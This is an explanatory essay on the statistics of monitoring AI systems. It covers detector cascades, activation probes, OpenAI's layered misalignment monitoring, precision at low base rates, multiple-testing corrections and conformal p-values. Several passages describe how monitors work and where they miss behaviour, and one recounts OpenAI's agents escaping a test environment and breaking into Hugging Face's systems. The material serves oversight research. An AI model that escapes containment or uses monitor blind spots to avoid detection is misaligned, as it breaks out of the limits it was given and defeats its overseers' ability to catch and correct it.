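An assessment takes little compute because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more tokens. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the flags go to offline review and don't block anything by themselves. But Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation, which is a downside for innocent users that a calculation based on reviewers' time leaves out.

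### Screening in two stages

A second detector can do the review instead of a person. A company can run a fast, sensitive detector on everything and send whatever it flags to a slower, more accurate one.

Suppose the first stage has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On the company's million sessions, it sends 950 positives and 49,950 negatives to the second stage, so its precision is 1.9%. The second stage catches 90% of the positives it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the negatives. That leaves 855 positives and about 500 negatives, which raises the precision to 63%.

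Running the second detector alone on all sessions would catch 900 positives and raise 9,990 false alarms, a precision of 8.3%. If the first stage filters the sessions, the second detector processes only 5.1% of them. The company then loses 45 correct alerts and avoids about 9,500 false alarms.

In odds, each stage multiplies the number of correct alerts per false alert by its ratio of recall to false-positive rate:

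(1 / 999) × (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.90 / 0.01) = 1.71.

The last factor has to use the second stage's error rates on sessions that the first stage flagged. These may be much worse than its error rates on ordinary sessions, because authorised security work that looks like an attack to one detector will often look like an attack to the other. The table keeps the second stage's false-positive rate on all traffic at 1% and changes only how far its errors overlap with those of the first:

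| Share of first-stage false alarms that the second stage also flags | False alarms left | Precision |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1% (errors unrelated) | 500 | 63% |
| 10% | 4,995 | 15% |
| 20% (complete overlap) | 9,990 | 7.9% |

In the last row, the first detector also flags every negative that the second detector flags. Using the first detector still avoids running the second on 95% of the traffic, but it no longer removes any of the second detector's false alarms.

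The company can find out which row it is in with fairly little labelling. It needs negatives that the first stage has flagged, which are easy to collect because they make up 98% of what that stage passes on. If the second stage flags none of 299 such negatives at a threshold fixed beforehand, the company can be 95% confident that the second stage's false-positive rate on them is below 1%. It can count the first stage's alerts without any labels. Together, these figures put an upper limit of about 0.05% on the whole system's false-positive rate. Establishing that limit directly would take almost 6,000 negatives.

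A second stage can't recover what the first one misses. In this example, the two stages together miss 145 positives, and 50 of these never reach the second detector. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, even though almost all of its alerts are false.

### Systems that start with a probe

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described systems of this kind that use an activation probe as the first stage. These systems screen for misuse by users rather than misbehaviour by the model, but the same arithmetic applies.

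*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a month of real Claude traffic, the system's first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% to a second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

So fewer than one in 100 of the probe's alerts ended in a refusal. Even if every refusal was correct, the probe's own precision was below 1%, assuming the second stage missed few of the harmful requests it received. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have made Claude unusable for many people, but the probe was still useful as a first stage.

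The main gain was a reduction in compute. An earlier version used a small language model as the first stage, which needed about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything takes 1 unit of compute, that version took 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. A probe adds almost nothing, because the model has already computed the activations, so the new version takes about 0.055 units. This is an eightfold reduction, the same as Cunningham and colleagues report. Compared with their original single classifier, which ran on an older model, the reduction was about fortyfold.

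There is no sign that the cascade reduced refusals. The single classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, the earlier cascade 0.036% and the new system 0.050%. Because the systems used different models and thresholds, we can't tell from these figures how often the two stages raise false alarms on the same traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence that probes and language-model classifiers make different mistakes. The scores of a probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, and averaging a probe with a classifier worked better than averaging two classifiers. The final system therefore keeps the probe's score and gives it slightly more weight than the classifier's. But they measured the correlation on attempts to get harmful answers, so it mostly reflects whether the detectors miss the same positives. The precision of a cascade depends on whether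 both stages flag the same harmless requests.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends only the prompts in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a combination that beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

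For rare behaviour, the upper threshold in this design has to be extremely strict. If 0.1% of the company's negatives scored above it, they would produce about 1,000 false alarms that the second stage would not check. Sending every high score to the second stage, as Anthropic does, avoids this and adds little work.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes how OpenAI has extended the same idea to four layers for its own agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and, for some traffic, a further automated investigation before a person responds.

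NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. The reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, the last automated layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation.

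These later layers should help most with overlapping errors. A second model that reads the same transcript may well make the same mistake as the first, but a network log can show whether the agent connected to a forbidden server, however the transcript looks.

Some traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer, including internal use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. Presumably they would flag so much of this traffic that screening it first would save little.

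OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. The technology news site Diario TI reports that the company is still assessing whether its probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

In the two-stage example, such a sample would look inefficient. The first stage leaves 949,100 sessions unflagged, and sending 5% of them, about 47,500, to the second stage would nearly double its workload. Those sessions contain 2.5 positives on average, and the second stage would produce two correct alerts and about 475 false alarms from them.

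The random sample is much more valuable if the first stage misses an entire kind of misbehaviour. Suppose 200 further sessions contain a new kind that the probes never flag. About ten of these sessions will be in the sample, and the second stage will flag about nine of those if its recall is still 90%. Without the sample, the company would find none of them, and its measured recall on familiar misbehaviour would not reveal the problem.

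An earlier alert can prevent more loss. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its improved monitors, which, according to NDTV Profit, raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. An alert then could have prevented nearly all of the damage, so even a very low precision would have been acceptable. Diario TI notes that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI had also improved the monitors after the incident, so their success on this case is weak evidence of their recall on future incidents.

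Where the product allows it, OpenAI's external monitoring can pause a conversation and show the user what it found. It doesn't routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. A false alarm that pauses the conversation interrupts the user, but the user often knows immediately whether the action was authorised, while a reviewer at OpenAI might take an hour to establish this.

### Ranking cases for a fixed number of reviews

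Many companies have a fixed number of reviewers, who will read as many sessions as they have time for, regardless of the detector's precision. Such a company doesn't need a threshold. It sorts the sessions by score, and the reviewers start with the highest.

Suppose they can read 1,000 of the million sessions. Choosing at random, they would find one bad session on average. This table shows how many they would find using some of the detectors from earlier sections:

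| How the company chooses 1,000 sessions | Bad sessions found |
| --- | ---: |
| At random | 1 |
| AUROC of 0.70, normal scores | 9 |
| AUROC of 0.90, normal scores | 95 |
| AUROC of 0.95, normal scores | 203 |
| AUROC of 0.90, with 10% of negatives above every positive | 0 |

The detector with an AUROC of 0.70 was useless as an alarm, but it is nine times as good as chance at choosing which cases to review, and the reviews cost the same either way. The last detector has a much higher AUROC but is worse than choosing at random, because reviewers would spend all their time on hard negatives. A company should therefore measure how many positives its detector ranks high enough to be reviewed, given the number of cases it can review.

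The order of review should also reflect how much harm each review could prevent. A session with a 2% chance of a $100,000 loss should come before one with a 30% chance of a $1,000 loss, since the expected losses are $2,000 and $300. Anthropic's self-assessment gives each conversation a priority score for this purpose. It flags 94% of high-priority conversations, compared with 78% of all the conversations that the stronger classifier flags, so most of its misses are less serious cases.

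Low-precision alerts become more informative when the company groups them by account. Suppose a detector has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and each account has 100 sessions. A harmless account will raise one alert on average, and the chance that it raises ten or more is below one in ten million if errors are independent. An account with 20 bad sessions will raise about 17. Reviewing only accounts with at least ten alerts would catch almost all such accounts with hardly any false alarms. But errors cluster within accounts, so a security firm doing legitimate work could easily exceed ten alerts. Grouping also doesn't help catch an agent that misbehaves only once.

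### Estimating how common a behaviour is

A company may want to know how often its agents misbehave without needing to identify every case. If it knows its detector's error rates, it can rearrange the earlier formula for the alert rate to estimate the frequency:

estimated frequency = (alert rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the running example, the alert rate is 1.079%, so the estimate is 0.079% / 79%, or 0.1%, which matches the true rate.

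A small error in the assumed false-positive rate ruins this estimate. Suppose the company believes the rate is 1.0% but it is actually 1.1%. The alert rate will be about 1.18%, and the corrected frequency will be 0.23%, more than double the true frequency. If the false-positive rate is actually 0.9%, the estimate will be negative.

Any error in the false-positive rate carries over almost in full to the estimate, and here that rate is ten times the frequency the company wants to measure. To estimate a frequency of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, the company would need about 1.5 million labelled negatives. With that many labelled sessions, it could simply count the positives. The correction works much better for common behaviour. If 10% of sessions were positive, the same mistake would raise the estimate only to about 10.1%.

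For rare behaviour, reviewing a random sample of the alerts is far more efficient. This measures precision directly, and

estimated frequency = alert rate × precision / recall.

If reviewers read 1,000 of the company's 10,790 alerts and find 74 bad sessions, the estimated frequency of bad sessions is 0.01079 × 0.074 / 0.8, or 0.1%. The 95% interval from sampling the alerts is roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. If recall is known, a thousand reviews give about the same accuracy as 1.5 million labelled negatives. The estimate is inversely proportional to recall, so if the true recall is 60% instead of 80%, the frequency is 0.13%.

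The false-positive rate matters less for comparisons over time, because it cancels out if it stays the same. If the frequency of misbehaviour doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, alerts per million sessions would rise from 10,790 to 11,580. This increase is about five times its standard error, so the company would almost certainly notice it. But a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.08% would produce about the same increase, and a new tool or a new group of customers could easily cause that. Reviewing samples of alerts from both periods would distinguish the two explanations.

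OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. Having different models continue the same set of past conversations, as in the simulation behind the Astra figures, keeps the tasks fixed. It doesn't guarantee equal false-positive rates, since a judge may wrongly flag one model more often than another because of its writing style.

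OpenAI also warns that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions, a detector with 80% recall needs about 3.7 million sessions to have a 95% chance of flagging it at least once. At a false-positive rate of 1%, those sessions would also produce about 37,000 false alerts.

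## Testing many detectors at once and reporting the result

The calculations so far have mostly treated the company's detector as the only one it built. In practice, a researcher who looks for a behaviour in a model's activations tries many probes and reports the best. If she trains five kinds of probe on each of 80 layers for ten behaviours, she has 4,000 detectors, each with its own p-value. Even if none of them carries any information, about 200 (5%) will have a p-value below 0.05.

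She therefore has to correct the p-values for the number of tests. She also needs new data to measure how good the best detector is, because the highest score in a large search is usually higher than that detector's true performance.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a well-known 2009 warning about uncorrected tests. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time didn't correct for the number of places it tested in the salmon's brain, so it found some where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations.

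The paper repeats the demonstration using BERT, an early language model, with random weights. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with the reviewer's opinion. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05, although the network has learned nothing.

The paper acknowledges that correcting for many tests would probably remove these findings. But a probe trained on the same random network also predicts the reviewer's opinion better than chance, and the correction might not remove that result. Comparing the network with other random networks, as described earlier, would show that training isn't the source of that result.

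### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 4,000 tests, a detector passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05 / 4,000, or 0.0000125. On average, at most 0.05 uninformative detectors will pass, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%. This holds even if the detectors' results depend on one another.

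The drawback is a loss of sensitivity. In a one-sided test on 20 positives and 200 negatives, a single detector needs an AUROC of about 0.61 to be significant, while one detector among 4,000 needs about 0.79.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never yields fewer significant results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / m, where m is the number of tests. If it is at or below that threshold, she compares the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), then the next with 0.05 / (m − 2), and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

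The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared findings that are false. The researcher chooses an acceptable share q and sorts the p-values as before. She finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most k × q / m, and declares the k smallest p-values significant, even if some of them exceed their own limits.

This table applies the three methods to ten invented p-values, with a significance level of 5% and q = 5%:

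| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
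| 9 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Seven of the p-values are below 0.05. One of them remains significant after Bonferroni correction, three after Holm and six after Benjamini-Hochberg. With 4,000 tests the gap can be much wider. If 400 detectors have p-values of 0.005 or less, all of them are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, while Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.0000125 or less.

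The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version, valid under any correlation, divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 8.9 for 4,000 tests.

The researcher also has to decide which tests to correct together. Abbasi and colleagues used Holm's method within families of comparisons defined in advance, such as the five tests that each left out one domain. They labelled a result borderline if it depended on the correction. A reasonable rule is to put two results in the same family if either could have become the main finding. If the researcher would have announced a probe for any of her ten behaviours, all 4,000 belong in one family.

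### A permutation test for correlated layers

Neighbouring layers of a language model usually have similar activations, because each layer makes a modest change to the output of the one before. Probes on them therefore tend to succeed or fail together. If the probes on all 80 layers gave identical scores, the researcher would in effect have done one test, but the Bonferroni correction would still divide her significance level by 80.

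A permutation test on the best score avoids this. The steps are:

1. Compute the AUROC at every layer and note the highest.
2. Shuffle the labels among the test sessions, leaving the scores alone.
3. Recompute every AUROC and note the highest again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 999.
5. Add one to the number of shuffles whose best AUROC was at least as high as the real one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one.

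This gives a p-value for the whole search. The shuffled searches contain the same correlations between layers as the real one, so the test is less strict when the layers are similar. With 20 positives and 200 negatives, the best layer needs an AUROC of about 0.72 to be significant if the 80 layers are independent, 0.67 if they behave like eight independent layers, and 0.61 if they are all the same. Bonferroni requires 0.72 in every case, so the permutation test is the better choice when layers are correlated.

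It also needs fewer shuffles. With B shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (B + 1), and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 are enough to get below 0.05. If the researcher instead ran a separate permutation test for each of the 4,000 detectors and applied a Bonferroni correction, she would need at least 79,999 shuffles to reach the corrected threshold of 0.0000125.

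The shuffle has to match the design of the experiment. If the test set contains ten runs of each task, the researcher should shuffle whole tasks. If she trained the probes on the same sessions, she has to retrain them after every shuffle. When behaviours have different numbers of positives, she should record the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the highest AUROC, because high AUROCs occur by chance more often when there are few positives.

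### How much the best score is inflated

A multiple-testing correction shows whether the best detector is informative, but it doesn't reduce its measured AUROC. With 20 positives and 200 negatives, the AUROC of an uninformative detector has a standard error of √(221 / 48,000), or 0.068. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 80 independent, uninformative detectors, one per layer, therefore has an expected AUROC of 0.5 + 2.43 × 0.068, or about 0.66.

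| Test set | Best of 10 | Best of 80 | Best of 4,000 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 20 positives, 200 negatives | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 100 positives, 1,000 negatives | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 positives, 1,000 negatives | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Using a larger test set reduces the inflation much more than testing fewer detectors does. Testing 4,000 detectors instead of 80 raises the best AUROC by less than 0.1, even on the smallest test set. Correlation between layers also reduces the inflation.

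Detectors that perform better than chance have the same problem. If ten independent detectors all have a true AUROC of 0.80, the highest measured AUROC among them will be almost 0.9 on the smallest test set in the table.

Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, trace three familiar failures of machine learning to this mechanism. An algorithm may choose the wrong feature, fit noise in its training data, or get worse results from a longer search. In each case it compares many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, without adjusting for how high the best of that many scores would be by chance. The remedies they discuss include Bonferroni's correction, randomisation tests like the one above, and cross-validation.

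The most reliable way to measure the winner is to test it on sessions that weren't used to choose it. A single test on fresh data needs no correction, and its AUROC isn't inflated. If none of the 80 layers had any information, the winner's AUROC would fall from 0.66 to 0.50 on average.

Fresh positives are hard to collect, though. With only 40, the researcher might use 20 to choose a layer and 20 to test it, which gives only a rough estimate of recall. Cross-validation uses all 40 for both purposes, but she has to choose the layer again in each fold, using only that fold's training data. If she chooses it once on all the data and then cross-validates only that layer, the result is still inflated.

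A test set is also fresh for only one use. If the winning detector does badly and she tries the runner-up on the same sessions, she has begun a new search. Gao fixed the AgentDojo test's list of 1,190 attempts in advance and used it once. Only 1,165 attempts finished, and Gao kept the failures on record without rerunning them. The test produced 38 positive cases instead of the required 40, and Gao didn't add two more.

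### Thresholds, prompts and seeds are also choices

A count of the detectors tested leaves out much of the search if the researcher tried several versions of each one. Suppose a researcher tests ten wordings of a judge's prompt on 20 positives, and each wording has a true recall of 60%. If their errors are independent, the best wording will catch about 76% of the positives on average. Judges that read the same sessions make similar mistakes, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but the best wording's measured recall would still be higher than its true recall on average.

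It is easy to forget to count the thresholds tried, because trying a new one takes no extra computation. In simulations with 200 calibration cases, Zhou and Wang chose the threshold that accepted the most cases while keeping the measured error rate among accepted cases within 5%. The true error rate exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common the errors were.

Their certified method treats every possible threshold as a separate test and applies a Bonferroni correction. A researcher who can choose among 200 thresholds needs 149 accepted cases without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, compared with 45 for one threshold fixed in advance.

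The choice of random seeds can also affect results. The published configuration of the jailbreak detector MTK ranked first or second among about 50 random draws on all four chat models. Randomly chosen seeds would rank this high less than once in a million times. The developers could legitimately have tuned the seeds on data separate from the reported test, but Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting results across several draws.

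### Every session is also a test

After choosing a detector, the company runs it on a million sessions, and scoring each session is also a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the session is negative and comes from the same distribution as the negatives in the calibration set.

The conformal p-value measures how unusual the session's score would be for a negative. With m calibration negatives, it is

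p = (1 + number of calibration negatives that score at least as high) / (m + 1).

If 7 of 9,999 calibration negatives score at least as high as a session, the session's p-value is 8 / 10,000, or 0.0008. A new negative is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that its p-value is 0.0008 or lower is at most 0.0008. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution.

The company can now apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the million p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the false discovery rate in this setting as the expected proportion of false rejections. A false rejection here is a false alarm, so the false discovery rate is the average of one minus precision over repetitions, where a batch with no alerts counts as zero.

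Suppose the company accepts a false discovery rate of 50% and ends up flagging 1,600 sessions. The highest p-value among them can be at most

1,600 × 0.5 / 1,000,000 = 0.0008.

This is the same 0.08% limit that the precision formula gave for 80% recall and 50% precision. The limits match because flagging every session with a p-value of t or less should produce at most about 1,000,000 × t false alarms, and Benjamini-Hochberg divides this number by the number of flagged sessions and requires the result to be at most q. It counts all million sessions as negatives instead of 999,000, which makes almost no difference when positives are rare.

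The method doesn't require the base rate, because it uses the number of sessions the company flags. If misbehaviour becomes more common, more sessions get very low p-values and the limit becomes less strict. If there is no misbehaviour, every alert is false, so a false discovery rate of 50% means the chance of raising any alert is at most 50%.

Benjamini-Hochberg can't improve the detector, however. If the scores of the company's detector are normal with equal spreads, the procedure with q = 50% would flag about 870 sessions and catch about 44% of the bad ones. Precision rises from 7.4% to 50% because the threshold is stricter. A company that can review many false alarms should choose a much higher q.

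### One calibration set for a million tests

With m calibration negatives, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1 / (m + 1), so the company needs enough of them for a p-value to reach the limit. It needs at least 1,249 for 1,600 flagged sessions and at least 99,999 for 20. So a few obvious cases among a million sessions can't pass this test without a very large calibration set, however high they score.

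All the p-values also depend on the same calibration negatives, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* stresses.

If the calibration set happens to contain few high-scoring negatives, the p-values of all million sessions will be too low. With 1,249 negatives, one set in 20 would give a true false-positive rate above 0.24% instead of 0.08%. The company would then get at least 2,400 false alarms along with its 800 correct alerts, so precision would be at most 25%.

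*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) examines this problem in simulations with batches of 1,000 cases, 10% of them outliers. Ordinary conformal p-values kept the false discovery rate within its limit on average over many calibration sets, but for a user with only one set, they did so reliably only if that set was very large. Adjusted p-values, which are somewhat higher, kept the rate within the limit for at least 90% of users. The company relies on a single calibration set, so it should use the adjusted p-values or a very large set.

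### Two false discovery rates

A paper that tests many probes and then monitors many sessions could report two false discovery rates with entirely different meanings.

| | Across detectors | Across sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One test | A detector on a labelled test set | A session that the detector scores |
| Null hypothesis | The detector has no information | The session is negative |
| False discovery | An uninformative detector that the researcher declares informative | A false alarm |
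| Meaning of a 5% rate | About 95% of the declared detectors have some information | About 95% of alerts are correct |

P-values corrected for testing many detectors still don't measure precision. For the earlier detector with an AUROC of 0.70, Bonferroni's correction for 4,000 tests raises the p-value from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 2 × 10⁻⁸. This is still very strong evidence that the detector's scores carry information about the behaviour, but the detector still raises about 670 false alarms for every correct alert. A reader who sees "false discovery rate controlled at 5%" in a paper that tests many detectors could easily and wrongly conclude that 95% of the alerts are right.

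### What three studies recommend reporting

Three of the studies discussed earlier give advice on reporting, mostly about the problems each one found. Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for detectors of hijacked agents. They ask for precision at stated base rates, such as 1% to 10%, along with the AUROC and the average precision reweighted to those rates. They also ask for the false-positive rate for each class of negative, the share of test tool calls that use familiar tools, and a simple baseline that reads only the text. Finally, they recommend that anyone who claims a detector fails on a new benchmark show that a detector trained on that benchmark can succeed.

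Computing intervals from the whole test set, as they advise, can make them narrower. An earlier version of their study instead discarded positives until attacks made up 2% of the sessions. For one classifier, the resulting interval for average precision was about two and a half times as wide as the one from reweighting.

Gao proposes a contract with eight fields, which a researcher fills in before the test:

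- the behaviour to detect;
- the information available to a detector that can't read activations;
- what counts as the same task, so that no task appears in both training and test data;
- when the monitor reads the score;
- the unit that can raise one alarm;
- the detector to compare against;
- the data and rule that set the threshold;
- the costs of running the monitor and handling its alarms.

Changing any field creates a new claim, which needs its own evidence or an argument that the old evidence carries over.

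Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate on traffic like that seen in deployment, recall for each family of attacks at a strict false-positive limit such as 1%, and results from several sets of reference examples. They would keep AUROC as a secondary measure.

| What to report | Abbasi and colleagues | Gao | Tehabsim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision at stated base rates | Yes | No | No |
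| Threshold set without test data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recall for each kind of attack | Yes | By group, where data allow | Yes |
| Unit that raises an alarm | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison with a simpler detector | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several draws of reference examples | No | No | Yes |
| Number of detectors and settings tried | No | No | No |

The most serious omission from Gao's contract is the base rate. A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate could satisfy the contract even though nearly all its alerts for a rare behaviour would be false.

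None of the three lists includes the number of attempts, although the studies report theirs fairly openly. Gao publishes a record of every line of work that produced results, including the rejected ones, and states that the intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons. Abbasi and colleagues say that most of their analyses were not true predictions, because they had already seen earlier versions of the results.

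The exception was their test of the judge AlignmentCheck. Before running it, they registered a hash of their plan, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone altered it. They predicted that at a 2% base rate the whole 95% interval for precision would lie below 50% on both benchmarks. The prediction held with Llama 3.3 70B but failed with Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose interval on AgentDojo reached 59%. Readers can trust the report of this failure more because the plan was registered before the test.

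As a control, Zhou and Wang recommend repeating the evaluation with calibration and test cases drawn at random from the same pool. If the false-alarm rate exceeds its limit there too, the cause is probably a programming error or an invalid method. If it exceeds the limit only on new kinds of cases, the traffic has changed.

### A specimen report

This invented report describes a probe for the company in the running example. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

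| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Use of a credential without clear permission, under a written labelling rule |
| Unit | One finished session, scored by its highest token score |
| Response to an alert | A person reviews the session |
| Detectors tried | 4,000 probes (80 layers, five kinds, ten behaviours), including 400 for this behaviour |
| Choice of probe | Highest recall at a 1% false-positive rate on 100 positives and 10,000 negatives, where it caught 87% |
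| Evidence of information | Permutation test on the best of the 400 probes, p = 0.001; p = 0.01 after Bonferroni for ten behaviours |
| Threshold | Set to catch 80% of another 100 positives, and registered with the analysis plan before the test |
| Test positives | 200 sessions on different tasks, 120 from incident reports and 80 from red-teaming |
| Recall | 160 of 200, or 80% (74% to 85%); 102 of 120 from incident reports, 58 of 80 from red-teaming |
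| Test traffic | 20,000 random sessions from last month; reviewers read all 216 that the probe flagged |
| False alarms | 200, or 1.0% (0.87% to 1.15%); 40 of them from 100 sessions of authorised security work |
| Simpler detector | A classifier that reads only the transcript caught 65% at the same false-positive rate |
| Not tested | New tools, attackers who know about the probe, misbehaviour that nobody had reported or provoked |

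The report then gives precision over a range of base rates:

| Base rate | Alerts per million sessions | Correct alerts | Precision |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0.01% | 10,079 | 80 | 0.8% (0.7% to 0.9%) |
| 0.05% | 10,395 | 400 | 3.8% (3.3% to 4.5%) |
| 0.1% | 10,790 | 800 | 7.4% (6.4% to 8.5%) |
| 0.2% | 11,580 | 1,600 | 13.8% (12% to 16%) |
| 1% | 17,900 | 8,000 | 45% (41% to 48%) |

The intervals are narrow because they include only sampling error in recall and the false-positive rate. The base rate affects precision far more, so a single precision figure with a narrow interval would mislead readers.

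The probe caught 87% of positives when the company chose it and 80% in the final test. Some of that drop is probably selection inflation. Listing both figures lets readers see the drop, but only the 80% belongs in a summary.

The random sample also gives a direct estimate of precision. Of the 216 flagged sessions, 16 were bad, or 7.4%, with an interval of roughly 4% to 12%. This estimate agrees with the table's figure for a base rate of 0.1%, and it doesn't depend on how the company found its 200 test positives.

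A one-sentence report could read, "At 80% recall, the detector raises about 12 false alarms for every correct alert when one session in 1,000 is bad." That would be more useful than the detector's p-value or its AUROC, which would be about 0.99 if the scores were normally distributed.

### When nobody knows the base rate

Researchers who don't know how common the behaviour is can still report a table of precision at a range of base rates. This mostly solves the problem, since each reader can use the row that fits. If the report leaves precision out, many readers will assume that the precision on the test set applies in deployment.

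The researcher can also turn the question round and calculate the base rate at which the detector becomes useful:

π / (1 − π) = [precision / (1 − precision)] × [FPR / recall].

For the specimen detector, at least half of the alerts are correct if at least 1.2% of sessions are bad. If the company needs a precision of only 0.5% to cover its review costs, as in the earlier example, the base rate has to be at least 0.006%, or about one session in 16,000. The company may not know whether the true rate is 0.05% or 0.2% but still be confident that it is above 0.006%, which is enough to justify reviewing the alerts.

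Once the detector is running, reviewing a random sample of traffic narrows the range. The 16 bad sessions in the specimen report suggest that about 20 of the 20,000 sessions were bad, a base rate of 0.1%. Counting error alone gives an interval of about 0.06% to 0.16%. An academic researcher without access to real traffic can't do this, but can publish the recall, the false-positive rates and the formula.

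### Looser rules for exploration

Strict corrections can do harm early in a project. A researcher who requires a p-value below 0.0000125 will discard weak signals that a better probe might have turned into a good detector. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

The exemption is reasonable, but many of the researcher's leads may be false. Suppose 40 of her 4,000 probes have real information, and a test at the 5% level detects 80% of them. She gets 32 real leads and 198 false ones, so about 14% of her leads are real. This is the precision formula again, with probes in place of sessions and a base rate of 1%.

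Testing all 230 leads on fresh data at the same significance level would leave about 26 real leads and 10 false ones, raising the share of real leads to 72%. That may be good enough if the next step is a cheap experiment. Alternatively, she could apply Benjamini-Hochberg with q = 20% and expect about one lead in five to be false.

She can therefore relax the significance level while exploring, but she should still count her attempts and label the results as exploratory. For example, Gao reports that training the refusal probe for low false-positive rates improved recall at the 10% limit. Because Gao had already seen the test results, Gao presents the improvement as a diagnostic, not as a method to adopt.
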